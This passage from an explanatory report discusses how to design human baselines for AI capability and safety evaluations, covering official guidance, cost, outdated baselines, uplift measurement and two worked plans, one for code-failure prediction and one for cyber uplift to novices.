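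Reed and two colleagues helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. The audit therefore measures how far company practice was from one group's proposal, not whether companies broke a rule they had accepted. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The companies could comment on the findings. Three reports from 2025 can't show what companies do now, and Reed and colleagues believe reports have become more detailed over time.

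Poor documentation is common outside safety testing too. Reuel and colleagues collected records for 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Software gathered the records from published sources, so it may have missed some information. But *HumanVQA*'s audit, in which a researcher checked every entry, found similar gaps in how human baselines were reported.

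### Guidance from official bodies

Official guidance supports human baselines but leaves much of their design to evaluators. In guidance issued in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that baselines are beneficial when an evaluation compares AI with an alternative, and that they "should themselves be statistically robust". They also help readers tell whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor, according to the Network. The guidance excludes uplift trials, assessments that need specialists and the interpretation of results, the areas where the choice of baseline matters most for safety.

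NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a draft for public comment in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST plans guidelines for other types of evaluation.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks companies that sign it to rigorously evaluate the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A company can show that a result is accurate by pointing to a large enough sample and adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. It can show that the result applies outside the test by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. It would struggle to show either if its human baseline were five hurried doctors.

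### When specialists are scarce

The most practical objection is cost. At the $200 an hour that McCaslin and colleagues use in their example, 15 experts working eight hours each would cost $24,000 before bonuses, and an expert in a rare field may be unavailable at any price.

A small panel may be enough if the model is far ahead or far behind, but it is a bigger problem when the scores are close. Researchers can also give specialists a representative part of the test and score the model on the same part, as Cowley and colleagues did with 200 trials from a much larger set. Adding more people does not correct for biased recruitment. Thirty virologists from one laboratory would give a precise estimate of that laboratory's ability, but it would be a poor estimate for virologists in general.

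Researchers who lack the resources for a good comparison can narrow their claim. "The model outscored five virologists from two universities" is less impressive than "the model outperforms virologists", but it is accurate, and others can add more virologists to the baseline later.

### When the baseline goes out of date

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI systems are rapidly surpassing expert baselines. Once a model far outperforms the experts, their score no longer helps distinguish it from the next model. A baseline also becomes outdated as more people use AI at work.

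Researchers can keep two baselines, one of people working without AI and one of people with their usual tools. They should date both and repeat only the second regularly. They also need to supervise the group without AI, because someone working at home can easily open a chatbot.

If the questions change as well, a set of questions given to both groups can link the old baseline to the new one, as the study for the Joint Research Centre recommends. Suppose people tested in 2024 averaged 60% on these shared questions and people tested in 2026 averaged 66%. If the 2026 group scores 70% on a new test, the 2024 group would probably have scored around 64%. This simple adjustment assumes that the gap between the groups is the same on the new test as on the shared questions.

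### Rank and absolute risk

A more basic objection in safety evaluation is that a model's rank among people matters less than how much harm it could cause. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that evaluations should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

This is a good reason not to rely on rank, but measuring the increase still requires a human baseline of similar people working without the model. Researchers should also report the success rates with and without the model. A model that raises success from 1% to 2% doubles the rate but adds only one success per 100 people, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% increases the rate by only a quarter but adds ten.

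Comparing models with older ones can hide a gradual rise in danger, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". The EU code allows such comparisons, letting a company treat a model as similarly safe if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a "safe reference model". The code limits ratcheting by requiring that the reference model either passed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code came out. A baseline of people working without AI provides a further check.

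### When to do without a measured baseline

McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline to be that testing people is infeasible or uninformative. It may be infeasible because of cost, law or danger, for example if the task involves making a banned substance. It may be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or because weaker models have already scored far above experts. A baseline is also unnecessary when the claim doesn't involve people, such as a claim that one model makes fewer errors than another.

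Companies then need another way to interpret the score. A company whose model is well behind the leading ones can compare its model's score with a stronger model's. Companies can also ask a panel of experts to agree on which scores would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a *Delphi process*, in which experts give their views over several rounds and reconsider them after seeing the group's answers. In their invented example, eight experts decide over three rounds that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning.

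Experts can reasonably say how much a given score would worry them, but they are less reliable at predicting what people would score. Before the laboratory trial, for example, virologists greatly overestimated how many unaided novices would succeed. Researchers can use such estimates to plan a study but should not report them as human performance.

Estimates are more acceptable for extremely hard questions. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, testing 100,000 randomly chosen people would give only a 63% chance of finding one who can. The study for the Joint Research Centre suggests testing people on moderately hard questions and extrapolating to harder ones with a statistical curve, or recruiting specialists to confirm that the harder questions can be solved. The extrapolated figures depend on the curve's assumed shape where there are no data, so researchers should report them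 separately from measured ones.

### Two worked plans

The plans below apply these steps to two invented evaluations. In the capability evaluation, a software company wants to know whether a model can predict which changes to the company's code will cause a failure. In the safety evaluation, an AI company wants to know whether its new model would help novices break into computer networks.

| Step | Capability: predicting failures | Safety: helping novices |
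|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model ranks changes by risk better than the company's reviewers | The model makes novices more likely to succeed than web access alone |
| People | 80 randomly chosen reviewers | 300 people with basic programming skills and no security training |
| Groups, assigned at random | 40 without AI; 40 with the AI tools they normally use | 100 with the web only; 100 who also have existing models; 100 who also have the new model |
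| Conditions | Same records as the model; usual time and other tools | Same goal, two days and an isolated practice network |
| Practice | 20 past changes with their outcomes, then no feedback | The same training in web search and language models for everyone |
| Cases | 1,000 past changes, 10% of which caused failures; 100 per reviewer | Three networks, assigned at random within each group |
| Other comparisons | Always answering "no failure"; a regression on the size of the change and past failures | A standard attack program; the new model working alone |
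| Main measure | Mean of the reviewers' individual AUCs, compared with the model's AUC | Share of each group that retrieves a marked file |
| Also report | Accuracy, Brier score, spread and best reviewer | Time taken, partial progress and effort |
| Rule set in advance | The claim holds if the model's lead over both groups is statistically significant | Rule out concern only if the 95% intervals stay below 25% success and below a 15-point rise over the web |

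In the capability evaluation, always answering "no failure" would be 90% accurate, which is why the main measure is AUC. Giving every change a 10% risk would give a Brier score of 0.09, so a useful forecaster has to score lower. At five minutes per change, the main test would take each reviewer a little over eight hours, which the company should spread over several days to limit fatigue. The total is about 670 hours of work.

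With 100 failures among the 1,000 changes, a model with an AUC of about 0.75 would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. If a pilot suggests that the model and the reviewers will differ by less than that, the company should add more changes before it adds more reviewers. The sample can include only changes that went live, since nobody knows whether the ones reviewers blocked would have failed, so the result would not measure how well the model or the reviewers judge the riskiest proposals.

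With groups of 100, the safety evaluation has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 25%. Suppose 10 people succeed with the web only and 12 with the new model. The estimated rise is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 11. The model may still help a little, but the company can rule out a rise of 15 points, and the success rate in the group using the model is clearly below 25%.

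If 24 people succeed with existing models and 27 with the new one, the new release seems to add little. The company still couldn't rule out concern, because the interval around 27% extends well above the 25% limit. If the new model breaks into the networks on its own, the novices' results could understate the danger, since a user may need to do little more than assign the task.
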